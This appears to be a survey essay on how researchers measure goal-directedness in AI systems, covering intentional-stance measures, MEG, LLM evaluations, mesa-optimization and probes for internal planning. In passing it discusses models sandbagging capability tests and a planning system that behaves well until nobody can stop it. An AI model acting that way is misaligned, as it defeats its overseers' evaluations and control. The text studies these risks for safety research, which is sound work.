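To take the intentional stance is to predict what a system will do by assuming that it has a goal. Several researchers have used this idea to measure *goal-directedness*, which is how well a system's behaviour is explained by assuming that it pursues a goal. They compare predictions that assume a goal with predictions that don't. The resulting measures are outcome measures because they use only behaviour, but a system's score depends on how closely it acts like a goal-seeker, not on how unlikely or robust its results are.

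### Agents and devices

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compared two explanations of the same behaviour. A *device* explanation states directly how the system responds to each input. An *agent* explanation states a goal and assumes that the system usually does whatever best achieves it. Each explanation gives the observed behaviour some probability. If the two explanations are equally likely to begin with, Bayes' rule gives

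P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

A falling stone is a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, since "heat when it is too cold" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, can play well without the program's usual search through future moves. A mechanical description of the network would be an enormous list of numbers, but "it wants to win at Go" is very short. The network therefore looks strongly like an agent, whereas the search definition would exclude it unless it turned out to run a search of its own.

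Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. In the device explanations, each move depends only on the previous move and what is directly in front of the triangle. In the agent explanations, the triangle heads for one of the balloons, with some mistakes.

| What the triangle did | Favoured explanation | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
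| Went straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 to 1 |
| Took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away | Agent | Nearly 100,000 to 1 |
| Headed for one balloon, then switched to another | Agent | Hundreds of trillions to 1 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 to 1 |

The inefficient trip gave stronger evidence of an agent than the direct one, probably because it was longer and so included more moves that the goal could explain. The triangle that switched balloons counted as an agent only when the agent explanation allowed the goal to change. Otherwise, the device explanation was strongly favoured. Neither explanation fitted random movement well, and it counted as a device only because there was no third option.

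The result also depends on which explanations the observer considers and how it weights them. If the observer weights devices by the length of the shortest program that describes them, one possible device is a planning program with a goal written into it, so an agent explanation's advantage over the device explanations can never exceed the length of that planner's description. Counting computing time as well weakens this limit, but the agent explanation's planning time is not counted, so almost everything may start to look like an agent. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing goals more heavily to compensate, which is a rather arbitrary fix.

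### Any behaviour fits some goal

An observer who can choose any goal can explain any behaviour, as with Dennett's lectern. For example, whatever a system did, it maximizes a utility function that gives 1 to the exact sequence of moves it made and 0 to every other sequence.

This matters for the argument that advanced AI will pursue goals. The argument starts from theorems showing, roughly, that anyone who cares about anything does best to give outcomes consistent values and maximize their expected sum. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that this doesn't imply goal-directed behaviour. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* illustrates his objection with a creature that just twitches but still maximizes some utility function. A reply to Shah, *comment on coherence arguments do not imply goal directed*, breaks the reasoning into two premises, that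 every behaviour maximizes some utility function and that not every behaviour is goal-directed. According to the reply, the conclusion is correct but misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

A measure therefore has to restrict the goals or penalise complicated ones. Orseau and colleagues' experiment allowed only four goals. Yudkowsky's requirement that a goal shorten the total description has a similar effect. Even so, more than one interpretation of a system's behaviour may remain. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) argues that a system can generally be interpreted as an agent in many ways, and questions whether testing if behaviour is optimal for some task can distinguish agents from non-agents, even in principle.

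### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* replaces the choice between agent and device with a score called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG). For a given utility function, MEG measures how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues that utility than by guessing at random.

The prediction can't simply be that the system always takes the best action, because one mistake would then have probability zero and ruin the score. MacDermott and colleagues instead consider a noisy goal-seeker for every level of competence. At each level of expected utility, they take the policy with the highest entropy, meaning the most random policy that does exactly that well. This avoids assuming anything about the system beyond its goal and how well it achieves it. For a single decision, the noisy policies have the form

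π_β(*a* | *s*) = e^(β*u*(*a*,*s*)) / (the sum of e^(β*u*) over all available actions)

where *u*(*a*,*s*) is the expected utility of action *a* in situation *s*. The number β sets the competence. At zero, all actions are equally likely, and as β grows, the best action becomes nearly certain. A negative β describes a system that avoids the goal. For a series of decisions, the value of an action also takes into account that later choices will be noisy. The score is then

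MEG = max over β of E[Σ (log₂ π_β(*a* | *s*) − log₂(1/*n*))]

where

- E is the average over what the system actually does.
- Σ adds up all its decisions.
- *n* is the number of actions available at each decision.

The term log₂(1/*n*) is the baseline, a prediction that every action is equally likely. (The paper uses natural logarithms, which give the result in *nats*. One nat is about 1.44 bits.)

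The paper's main example is a mouse with cheese to its left or right, each with probability 1/2. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. Suppose the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting β is ln 2, or about 0.69, because that noisy policy also goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is then

0.8 × log₂ 0.8 + 0.2 × log₂ 0.2 = −0.72

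The baseline gives −1, so the mouse scores 0.28 bits. Other mice score as follows:

| How often the mouse goes toward the cheese | Best-fitting β | MEG (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Infinite | 1 |
| 80% | 0.69 | 0.28 |
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | −0.69 | 0.28 |

Fitting β keeps the choice of units for utility from affecting the result, which was a problem for several earlier measures. If β were fixed at 1, the goal would predict that the mouse gets the cheese with 88% probability. Doubling the utilities would raise this to 98%, so a mouse that always gets the cheese would seem more goal-directed. When β is fitted, halving it cancels the doubling.

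The last row of the table shows that a mouse that avoids the cheese scores as high as one that seeks it equally reliably. The same thing happens on the 4-by-4 board when the red paint is in the corner opposite the flag. If we measure utility by closeness to the flag, every step toward red is a step away from the flag, so the red-following rule scores as high for the flag as for red. MacDermott and colleagues note that one could make the score negative when a system does worse than random, and a safety team would want that version.

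A goal can leave part of a controller's behaviour unexplained. When the token is two squares directly below the flag, only "up" brings it closer, so a controller that moves up scores log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits, for that decision. If the flag is up and to the left, "up" and "left" are equally good, and the goal gives each a probability of 1/2. The controller then scores only 1.3 bits, because the goal of reaching the flag doesn't explain why it moves vertically first. The look-up table, the rule and the planner all get the same scores.

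### When nobody knows the goal

Sometimes an observer suspects that a system has a goal but doesn't know what it is. For example, a content recommender might be trying to change its users' preferences in some unknown way. MEG then uses the highest score that any utility function in a chosen class achieves, such as the class of all utility functions over certain features of the world. If the only feature is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three such functions, in which the mouse wants the cheese, wants to avoid it, or doesn't care.

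Choosing features that exclude the system's own actions guards against invented goals. If utilities could be defined over actions, every deterministic policy could get the maximum score. For this reason, the paper considers it uninformative to measure a language model's goal-directedness toward its own output text. But if the features include a full history of the board, they reveal every move, and any behaviour will again fit some goal. If they leave out what the system is actually optimizing for, the score can be misleadingly low.

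MacDermott and colleagues also proved that if a system can affect a later outcome only through certain earlier events, its score for those events, across all utility functions over them, is at least as high as its score for the later outcome. For example, a system that steers toward something next week must show at least as much goal-directedness toward the state of the world tomorrow. This helps a tester who can't wait a week, but the score alone doesn't distinguish a final goal from a step toward one.

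The experiments used CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and must reach the top right while avoiding a cliff along the top row. Wind sometimes pushes it toward the cliff. The goal is worth +10, the cliff −10 and other squares −1. In one experiment, the researchers measured the best policies for goal regions of different sizes. They calculated the score for the actual reward and also searched for the best-fitting goal, using a small neural network to represent possible utilities over squares.

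| Size of goal region | MEG for the actual reward (nats) | MEG for the best-fitting goal found (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger region is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence of a goal, although the score rises slightly for the largest region. The other column stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest part of the region, and a goal that includes only those squares predicts its path better than the real reward does. The search for a goal therefore found one that was narrower than the truth. If someone blocked the nearest squares, the two goals could give different predictions. (In the first row, the best-fitting goal should score at least as high as the actual reward. It scores lower because the search isn't guaranteed to find the best goal.)

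MEG covers only the situations in which someone has measured it, which seriously limits its use for predicting dangerous generalization. Goals that coincide in training, such as reaching the flag and reaching red on the board, get the same score. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the system's surroundings might separate its true goals from goals that only correlate with them, but they leave this to future work. Computing the score also requires running other policies in the same environment, so a record of the system's past behaviour isn't enough.

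### Comparing two ways of generating policies

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, don't ask which goal fits a policy. They ask whether the policy looks like the product of *some* goal. One way to generate a policy is to pick every action at random. Another is to pick a reward function at random and then find a policy that is optimal or nearly optimal for it. Their score is

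*G* = P(policy | random reward) / P(policy | random actions)

To see how this works, imagine two rooms where an agent can stay or switch at each step, and each room has a random reward. The best policy is always to go to the room with the higher reward and stay there. There are four possible policies:

- "Go to the first room and stay" and "go to the second room and stay" are each optimal half the time. Choosing actions at random produces each with probability 1/4, so both score 2.
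- "Never switch" and "always switch" are never optimal, so both score 0.

In larger environments, nobody can list every reward function, so Xu and Rivera generate many policies in both ways and train a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a policy a probability *p* of having come from a random reward, the policy's score is *p*/(1 − *p*).

They guard against convoluted goals by using *sparse* rewards, which assign a value to only a few states or transitions. In 10,000 small random environments, the classifier's most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in place. Policies with high scores stayed in place less often and moved through states with more exits. But the classifiers couldn't reliably distinguish between policies made from sparse rewards and those made from ordinary random rewards, so the guard was hard to apply.

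Xu and Rivera also fine-tuned the language model LLaMA-2-7B on mathematics problems, using errors on either one random token (a word or piece of a word) or every token in an answer. They treat training on one token as the counterpart of a sparse reward. A classifier that used the models' internal activity could tell the two kinds of model apart, even when the models had trained on a different set of problems. This shows that the classifier can recognize a training method, which is much weaker than showing that it can recognize that a model pursues a goal.

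### Whether language models use the abilities they have

A system can want something and be bad at getting it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore compare a model's performance with what its own abilities would allow:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of its abilities − random result)

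A score of 1 means the model does as well as it can, even if that isn't very well. The tests used three to five virtual blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had an error of about 10%.

| Task | What the model had to do |
|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them |
| Cognitive Effort | Use the stated heights to divide the blocks into two towers as equal as possible |
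| Plan and Execute | Build those two towers, although some actions went wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia passages sometimes appeared |
| Combined | Do the same without knowing the heights beforehand |

To estimate what a model could do, the researchers tested its skills separately. For the first task, they asked it only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size but always stacked the two blocks that seemed tallest. Two blocks picked at random have an average combined height of 15 cm. If the simulated builder's towers averaged 17 cm and the model's averaged 16.5 cm, the model would score 0.75.

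In March and April 2025, Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, all now well out of date. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored highest, but most models didn't fully use their abilities. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements, but built a poor pair of towers without doing so.

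The goal-directedness score differed from task success. No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but the same two leading models still had very high goal-directedness scores on it. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building specified towers when that was the whole task, but did no better than the others on the larger task, which lowered their scores. The models' ranking was roughly the same across the four tasks, and similar in a test of whether they would rebuild a fallen tower. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" helped only a little.

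Models may do worse simply because a larger task involves more text. The researchers tested this by leading the Gemini models through the separate steps in one long conversation. The models generally did better than on the full task, so length wasn't the main cause. A competing goal is harder to rule out. For instance, developers often train models to be brief, and a model with the goal of finishing quickly will take fewer measurements. The score covers only the goal in the prompt, so a low score doesn't show that a model has no goals. The method also assumes that models use their full ability on the separate tests. If a model deliberately did badly on them, it would seem less able, and its score on the full task would rise.

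### Poor performance and harmless goals

An agent can have a low MEG because it is incompetent, even if it always pursues its goal. For example, one mouse always follows its nose, but its nose is right only 60% of the time. Another has a perfect sense of smell but is often distracted, and also reaches the cheese 60% of the time. An observer who knows only where the cheese is gives each mouse a MEG of 0.03 bits. Everitt and colleagues' formula gives the first mouse a score of 1, because it does as well as it can, and the second a score of (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2.

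MEG can also separate them if the observer knows what each mouse smelled. Assuming that the first mouse wants cheese then predicts its every move, and its score rises to a full bit. Clumsiness is harder to correct for. In CliffWorld, the best policy for a one-square goal scored 37.8 nats for the actual reward, but a policy that acted at random 10% of the time scored only 2.4. This is probably because the best-fitting noisy policy has to earn the same average reward as the agent, and a few random steps off the cliff lower that average a lot. The matching policy is then very noisy and predicts the agent's careful steps badly. The partly random policy still scored 26.1 nats for the best-fitting goal, so most of the evidence that it had *some* goal survived. Consistent failure can reflect limited ability, which is one reason *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness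 in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behaviour with probes of a model's internals.

A high score doesn't mean that a system is dangerous. MEG measures how predictable the choices are, given the goal, and doesn't depend on what the goal is or how much harm it could do. It also adds up over decisions, so a program that plays a thousand perfect games of noughts and crosses can score hundreds of bits, while a single yes-or-no decision to release a pathogen can never score more than 1 bit.

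Xu and Rivera consider a version of this problem in which an AI cares only about its next step and so may have little effect on the world. They argue loosely that such a policy would score low, because many other policies would take the same next step and do just as well. Even if they are right, their argument concerns how far ahead a system looks, not what its goal would lead to. In the two-room example, "go to the first room and stay" scores 2 whether the room contains cheese or explosives. A safety team would still have to find out what the goal is and what pursuing it would do.

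### Whether goal-directedness is objective

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Some of their objections concern odd cases. If there is no cheese, every strategy is equally good at getting it, so a wandering mouse looks like an optimal cheese-seeker. If a black hole will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes, random movement is an optimal way to reach the black hole.

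MEG gives both cases a score of 0. When every policy has the same expected utility, the best prediction is the most random policy, which is also the baseline. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that 0 is also the highest possible score in the first case, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed toward the cheese. But a shared score of 0 is reasonable when the goal predicts nothing. The mouse might still want cheese, but a test without cheese can't show it.

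Their objection about how finely to describe a goal is stronger. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. A tester can rule out some of these descriptions, for instance by swapping the cheese for bread, but it is always possible to add another condition, and no experiment will settle them all. For safety, it is enough to distinguish the goals that would lead to importantly different behaviour, but someone has to think of those goals first.

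The causal diagrams behind MEG also assume a single decision-maker. If two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations grow exponentially. We can treat the second mouse as part of the first one's surroundings if it follows a fixed policy, but not if the two keep adapting to each other, as AI systems increasingly might.

Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside would help, because different systems can implement the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks on one of two classification tasks, then trained other classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. These classifiers did no better than chance. The researchers conclude that the goals aren't directly encoded in the weights, though they acknowledge that their choice of classifier could explain the result.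 But the weights determine what a network does, so anyone could tell which task it had learned by running it on examples from both. The experiment therefore leaves open whether a better way of reading the weights would work.

They propose watching AI systems interact in realistic simulations instead of trying to assign them goals. They accept that measures of goal-directedness may still be useful in suitable settings if researchers make their assumptions clear. The measures' creators take a similar view. Orseau and colleagues call their probability subjective, and MacDermott and colleagues describe MEG as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides.

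Rajcic and Søgaard also argue against looking for goals inside a system, using the example of a mouse that learns to look for something yellow and so finds cheese. Since nothing inside the mouse represents cheese, they conclude that a goal lies partly in the environment. But a safety team would find it more useful to discover "yellow", because it predicts what the mouse will do in a room with a lemon.

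## The definition that requires internal search

To find "yellow" inside the mouse, a researcher would need some idea of what form a goal takes inside a system. Hubinger and colleagues' search definition provides one.

The definition requires options, a procedure that searches through them and an explicit objective for scoring them. The planner on the board has all three. Its options are the routes on its map. It generates and compares these routes, scoring each one against an objective stored in its memory, which is to get the token to the flag in as few steps as possible. Options can also be outputs, strategies or whole policies. Gradient descent is an optimizer too, because it searches through possible settings of a network's weights for those that give a low training error. An ordinary image classifier generally isn't an optimizer, even though gradient descent has optimized it, because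 it doesn't search for anything when it labels a photograph.

Hubinger and colleagues use the term *mesa-optimizer* for a trained network that does search, with "mesa" meant as the opposite of "meta". The term refers to the whole network, not to an agent inside it. The training process is the *base optimizer*, and what it selects for is the *base objective*. The *mesa-objective* is the objective that the network's own search uses. It is whichever one happened to produce good results in training, and programmers don't choose it as they choose the base objective.

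### Why the definition looks inside

Hubinger and colleagues also define a *behavioural objective*, which is the objective an ideal observer would infer from a system's behaviour. Any system has one, even a brick, though it may be as trivial as the goal of Dennett's lectern. A mesa-optimizer actually uses its mesa-objective to choose its actions, so Hubinger and colleagues expect that objective to keep predicting the system's behaviour when its surroundings change.

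Hubinger gave another reason in a 2021 interview on AXRP, Filan's podcast. If a network that searches and one that relies on heuristics (rules of thumb) behave identically in training, like the controllers on the board, their training scores can't explain why a developer gets one and not the other. The explanation has to be *inductive biases*, the tendencies of a training process to favour some networks, such as simpler ones, over others that perform equally well. These biases act on the internals, so asking whether they favour optimizers requires saying what an optimizer looks like inside. Filan objected that gradient descent selects mostly on behaviour, which makes it easier to predict that networks will *behave* like optimizers. Hubinger agreed that it selects mostly on behaviour, but Filan's prediction covers only situations like those in training.

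In *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues use the definition to ask when training would favour search. Suppose training can apply *P* bits of optimization to choosing a policy, and there are *N* situations that each need a different policy. If training spends everything on heuristics, each situation gets *P*/*N* bits. Training could instead spend *f*(*x*) bits on producing a network that searches, which then contributes *x* bits of its own in whatever situation it meets. Each situation then gets

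(*P* − *f*(*x*))/*N* + *x*

For example, let *P* be 1,000 bits, and suppose that a search contributing 20 bits costs 500 bits to produce:

| Number of situations | Bits per situation, heuristics only | Bits per situation, with search |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 70 |
| 25 | 40 | 40 |
| 100 | 10 | 25 |

Search is better once there are more than 25 situations. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and it probably exaggerates the advantage of search, because one heuristic can often cover many situations. On the board, a single rule about red handles all 16 starts. Hubinger and colleagues also argue that search can be a compact way to store a complicated policy, since a program that solves any maze may be shorter than a list of turns through one long maze. But a penalty on running time would favour answers worked out in advance.

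The larger hope was that researchers could find a network's objective and inspect it. Knowing the mechanism should also help them predict failures. Mikulik, who co-wrote the paper, conceded to a critic that knowing a mesa-objective won't let us predict behaviour if the system's model of the world is wrong, but replied that the internal view at least lets us expect this. For example, the planner with an out-of-date map still aims for the flag while pushing the token against a wall.

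The underlying worry in the 2019 paper is a system that pushes coherently toward an unsafe objective. The paper states in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for that.

### What counts as explicit

The planner stores its goal in one known place, but a trained network has only a very large number of unlabelled weights. Matthew Barnett, who criticized the definition in *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?* (2019), took "explicit" to mean that someone could easily extract the information. A commenter asked why an objective encoded in a network's connections shouldn't count. On Barnett's reading, a system could become an optimizer when someone invents a better tool for extracting its objective, although the definition was supposed to describe the system itself. If any encoding counts, "explicit" excludes very little.

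Mikulik thought the answer might depend on how AI developed. If progress came mainly from larger models and more computing power, AI systems would probably represent objectives roughly as people do. If it came from designs with a separate component for each job, their objectives would be more explicit. Mikulik tentatively preferred such designs for safety, but expected the larger models to perform better given enough computing power.

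Even an objective that is labelled in the code can be misread. In the AXRP interview, Filan described a maze program in which a variable called "my_utility" holds the length of a path. Another variable, "my_maximizer", should hold a function that maximizes, but a bad programmer has assigned it one that minimizes, so the program finds the shortest path. Hubinger answered that the program's real objective is the negative of the labelled one, and that a tool that could read the names but not the code behind them would infer the opposite objective.

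A stored score therefore has no meaning apart from the procedure that uses it. A network could use the same stored distances to pick the route that ends closest to the flag or the one that ends farthest from it. Someone who found those distances in the network would still have to find out how it uses them.

### What counts as search

The definition sets no minimum number of options. Barnett argued that a brain usually considers at most three or four alternatives before it acts, so most of the optimization comes from the heuristics that suggest good ones. Suppose a person could do any of about a million things (2²⁰), and habit narrows these to four. Habit then accounts for 18 of the 20 bits of optimization, and the final choice for only 2. One commenter replied that such final choices also train the habits, so they may matter most in the long run even if they contribute little to any one decision.

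Barnett's example is a simple network that plays a maze game called Chests and Keys, where going to the nearest key is a good way to earn reward. The network follows a wall until it sees a key and then moves toward it. The only selection happens at the end, when the program picks the move with the highest number in the network's output. Barnett thought this was hardly optimization.

Mikulik was less sure about a *deep Q-network*, or DQN, and admitted to being confused about it. A DQN learns to predict how much reward each action will eventually bring, then takes the action with the highest prediction. If the learning goes well, the predictions may amount to an explicit objective, and picking the highest may be a rudimentary kind of optimization. Other training methods, such as PPO (proximal policy optimization), adjust a network's choice of actions directly, and the network doesn't have to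 represent an objective.

Suppose we replace the look-up table's 16 moves with 80 numbers, one for each of the five possible moves from each of the board's 16 squares. Each number is how many steps would remain after that move, and the controller picks the move with the lowest number, breaking ties as before. Its behavior doesn't change. If picking the best of five stored numbers counts as search, then rewriting the table has turned it into an optimizer. But Hubinger and colleagues hold that a model that learns a separate output for every input will never be a mesa-optimizer. It would be more useful to ask whether a system looks up its scores or computes them by predicting where each option leads, as the planner does, though the definition doesn't make this distinction.

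### Whether people are optimizers

Hubinger and colleagues use humans as an example of mesa-optimizers. Evolution, the base optimizer, selects organisms for passing on their genes. Plants only follow heuristics that evolution selected, while people also plan, and some decide not to have children.

Barnett objected that people clearly don't meet the definition, because most of the optimization they do is implicit. Someone who listed possible actions in a spreadsheet, wrote down their costs and chose the one with the lowest cost would meet it. But people don't usually walk around, look for food or talk to each other that way, and Barnett expected that extracting a consistent objective from a human brain would be very difficult. Barnett argued that if people are dangerous without being mesa-optimizers, dangerous generalization doesn't require a mesa-optimizer.

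One commenter asked for examples of people being highly dangerous without explicit planning, and pointed out that the September 11 attackers must have planned. Another imagined three prisoners. Alice thinks only about escape. Carol makes no plans, though she would walk out through an open door. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the other hour watching the guards and thinking hard about how to get out. If the prison has five layers of security that each work 90% of the time and fail independently, Carol has a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding that all five have failed. Bob, however, will look for a way to make them fail together. The prison's architect should therefore treat him like Alice, even though his life is much more like Carol's.

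The commenter concluded that we should ask whether search in pursuit of a bad goal explains any appreciable part of a system's behaviour, rather than all of it. This answers Barnett's argument from human beings, since dangerous people plan some of the time, but it doesn't show that danger requires planning. Barnett had no realistic counterexample ready, but offered one in January 2020, an agent that runs on a switch statement (a fixed list of cases and responses).

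Shah replied that the definition still matters because it affects which solutions people try. A team might develop tools to find the mesa-objective in a network's weights, and Shah doubted that these would work on a system like Bob.

In the later AXRP interview, Hubinger called people mesa-optimizers "of a form", though not central examples. Nobody searches for the best way to move each muscle, but people sometimes compare strategies and change their habits accordingly. Filan asked whether someone who plans to play Go, and then plans their moves, is a mesa-mesa-optimizer. Hubinger thought not, because the person is probably using the same machinery for a different objective. That is a problem for identifying a system's mesa-objective, because machinery that can switch objectives may not have a single one.

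Hubinger also guessed that most trained systems at the time didn't search. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2 at a professional level, behaved as though it wanted to win but probably relied mostly on heuristics. Researchers have since found some networks that do search.

### Selection and control

Demski (2019) argued in *Selection vs Control* that people use "optimization" for two different things. A *selection* process can try many options, find out how good each one is and keep the best. For example, simulated annealing, a standard optimization algorithm, repeatedly changes a candidate solution and tests the result. A *control* process gets only one attempt. A heat-seeking missile makes one flight, and each adjustment affects where it can go next.

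This explains why Yudkowsky's measure is easier to apply to a selection process than to a missile. We can compare the result of a selection process with a random draw from the options it searched. A missile never tries its other possible flights, so someone has to decide which flights to include in the default distribution.

A thermostat is a controller that stores a target temperature, but it responds to what it senses without trying anything out first, so it doesn't meet the search definition. A guided missile may have a simple model of where its target is and a formula that turns this into steering. If so (Demski wasn't sure how real missiles work), it reasons about how to achieve a goal but still doesn't meet the definition. A chess program is also a controller, because it can't take back its moves in a real game. But it chooses each move by selection, examining many possibilities first,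 so it meets the definition. Demski thought systems become "agent-like" somewhere before this point, and that a definition limited to selection leaves out some powerful controllers, such as plants.

A controller that searches internally can search well and still produce a bad outcome. If the planner's map is missing a wall, the planner still selects the best route on the map, but it may never get the token to the flag.

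Demski considered several ways to draw the boundary and found exceptions to each:

- Selection usually gets better feedback, but a thermostat with a perfect thermometer is still a controller.
- In control, earlier choices usually affect how good later ones are. This isn't true of someone choosing repeatedly between slot machines with unknown odds, but they have to live with every loss, so Demski still counts it as control.
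- Selection usually cares only about the final result, but natural selection has no final result.

Demski suggested that selection and control might be two ways to analyse a system rather than two kinds of system. The boundary is still hard to draw. In *On Goal-Models*, Richard Ngo (2026) writes that a student who hopes to run a major company is selecting between plans, while someone already running one is mostly controlling. A commenter objected that the student is also controlling, because they can try only one career. A dancer who learned half a dozen dances and let a coach choose the best would be closer to selection.

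In 2020, Demski applied the distinction to what networks learn. *Mesa-control* covers any learned strategy that effectively steers toward an objective, and *mesa-search* is the kind that searches explicitly. Other kinds include memorized responses and direct solutions, such as using calculus to find a minimum without trying any values. Some reasons to expect networks to learn search also apply to mesa-control in general.

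The dangers may differ, however, because a system that plans could work out that it should behave well until nobody can stop it. Demski thinks a controller without search might also be severely misaligned, but not by planning such a betrayal. Demski later argued in *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles* (2021) that the most useful definition of "mesa-optimizer" doesn't require explicit search. If systems that meet a weaker definition are similarly dangerous, researchers need stronger methods to prevent them.

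### Keeping the goal and dropping the search

Barnett wanted to stop relying on the concept of mesa-optimizers and talk instead about malign generalization, in which a trained system's results are so bad that we would rather it failed completely. Barnett argued that until researchers understand the cause, a plain description of the failure is better than a theory that may be wrong.

Mikulik agreed that the paper focused too narrowly on search, but thought that Barnett's alternative gave up too much. Mikulik was willing to drop the paper's claim that agents are well described as optimizers, and wanted to keep its claim that a system's own goals generally differ from the reward that shaped it, which Mikulik called "Mesa≠Base". This second claim doesn't depend on how goals work, and it holds for people even if they don't meet the search definition.

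A commenter placed this between two other positions:

| Position | What researchers should worry about |
|---|---|
| Most general | The system generalizes in any harmful way |
| Middle | The system acts as if it has a goal, and that goal differs from the training objective |
| Most specific | The system contains an explicit search, world model and utility function |

The commenter wanted researchers to test their proposed solutions against the middle case, but worried that most readers of the paper were thinking of the most specific one. Mikulik agreed, and admitted to usually meaning the middle case by "mesa-optimiser".

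The red-following rule is a middle case. Training rewarded it for reaching the flag, but it heads for red. The search definition excludes it because it doesn't search. The rule will follow red paint wherever someone puts it, and describing its failure only as malign generalization would leave out this fact, which is the most useful one about it.

The middle position makes goals harder to find, because a system no longer has to store them in a readable form. Its behaviour in training can't show whether it is pursuing red or the flag. Mikulik noted that there is evidence besides behaviour, since neuroscientists can study the brain processes that play the role of goals.

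Dropping the search requirement also means losing a convenient way to divide the problem. With a mesa-optimizer, a team can check whether the training objective matches what people want, and then whether the mesa-objective matches the training objective. If both match, the system is trying to do what people want. But as *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* notes, this reasoning works only if there is a mesa-objective. The red-following rule has none, so the team would have to work out what the whole rule does, or move the paint and see where the token goes.

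## Evidence of search inside trained networks

In 2021, Hubinger guessed that most trained systems didn't search, but nobody had a good way to check. To find search, a researcher has to look for options, a way of comparing them and an objective among a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes from each input using weights that stay fixed after training.

A *probe* is a small separate model that learns to predict some fact from a network's activations. On the 4-by-4 board, a researcher could record what happens inside a controller and train a probe to predict the token's move three turns later. If the probe succeeds on new recordings, the activations contain enough information to predict the move, but the controller may not have planned it. The token's current square determines all the look-up table's future moves, so a probe that reads only the square could predict moves that the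 table hasn't looked up yet.

An *intervention* tests whether a network uses the information. The researcher changes some activations during a run and checks whether the behaviour changes to match. In *activation patching*, the replacement activations come from a run on a different input.

Probing and activation patching can lead to different conclusions. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) gave language models the first line of a rhyming couplet and probed their activations at the line break. In the largest models of three families, the probe could often predict the coming rhyme. Ma and Rui then replaced those activations with ones from a couplet with a different rhyme. The second line took the new rhyme up to 63% of the time in Gemma-3-27B, but almost never in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. Those two models got the rhyme from the last word of the first line and made almost no use of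 the information at the line break.

### Choosing a word in advance

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that a model is planning only if it has an activation that causes a later word and it chooses the preceding words to fit that word. For example, to complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to select "accountant" before it can choose "an" over "a".

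Of five Qwen-3 models tested, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reliably chose "an" when it was correct. Switching off the activations that represented the planned word made "an" less likely. When a model had wrongly chosen "a", multiplying those activations by five often made "an" more likely.

Couplets gave weaker results. Hanna and Ameisen could make the larger models switch to a new rhyme about 40% of the time, but the words leading up to it suited the new rhyme no better than the original words did. They contrast this with a 2025 study by Lindsey and colleagues, in which Claude 3.5 Haiku followed a line ending in "grab it" with one ending in "rabbit". Changing the planned word in that study also changed the words before it. *What's the plan?* (2026) also looks for both parts of planning, and reports evidence of it in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Researchers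 therefore don't yet agree on how common planning is.

Even the clearest of these cases does not meet the search definition, because a model can select "accountant" early without comparing it to anything else.

### Looking ahead in chess

Chess made it easier to look for search, because researchers can check which future moves are best. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network from Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, without the human-written search program the engine normally combines it with. On its own, the network picks a move in a single pass.

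"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" used about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker one didn't. In each puzzle, the paper looked for signs of the player's second move, the one after the opponent's reply. The network keeps separate activations for each square of the chessboard. Patching the activations for the square where that later move would land made the correct first move less likely, on average by the equivalent of a fall from 50% to 13%. Apart from two squares that were expected to matter anyway, the largest effect from any other square was equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%. A probe could identify the later move 92% of the time, compared with 15% in an untrained copy of the network.

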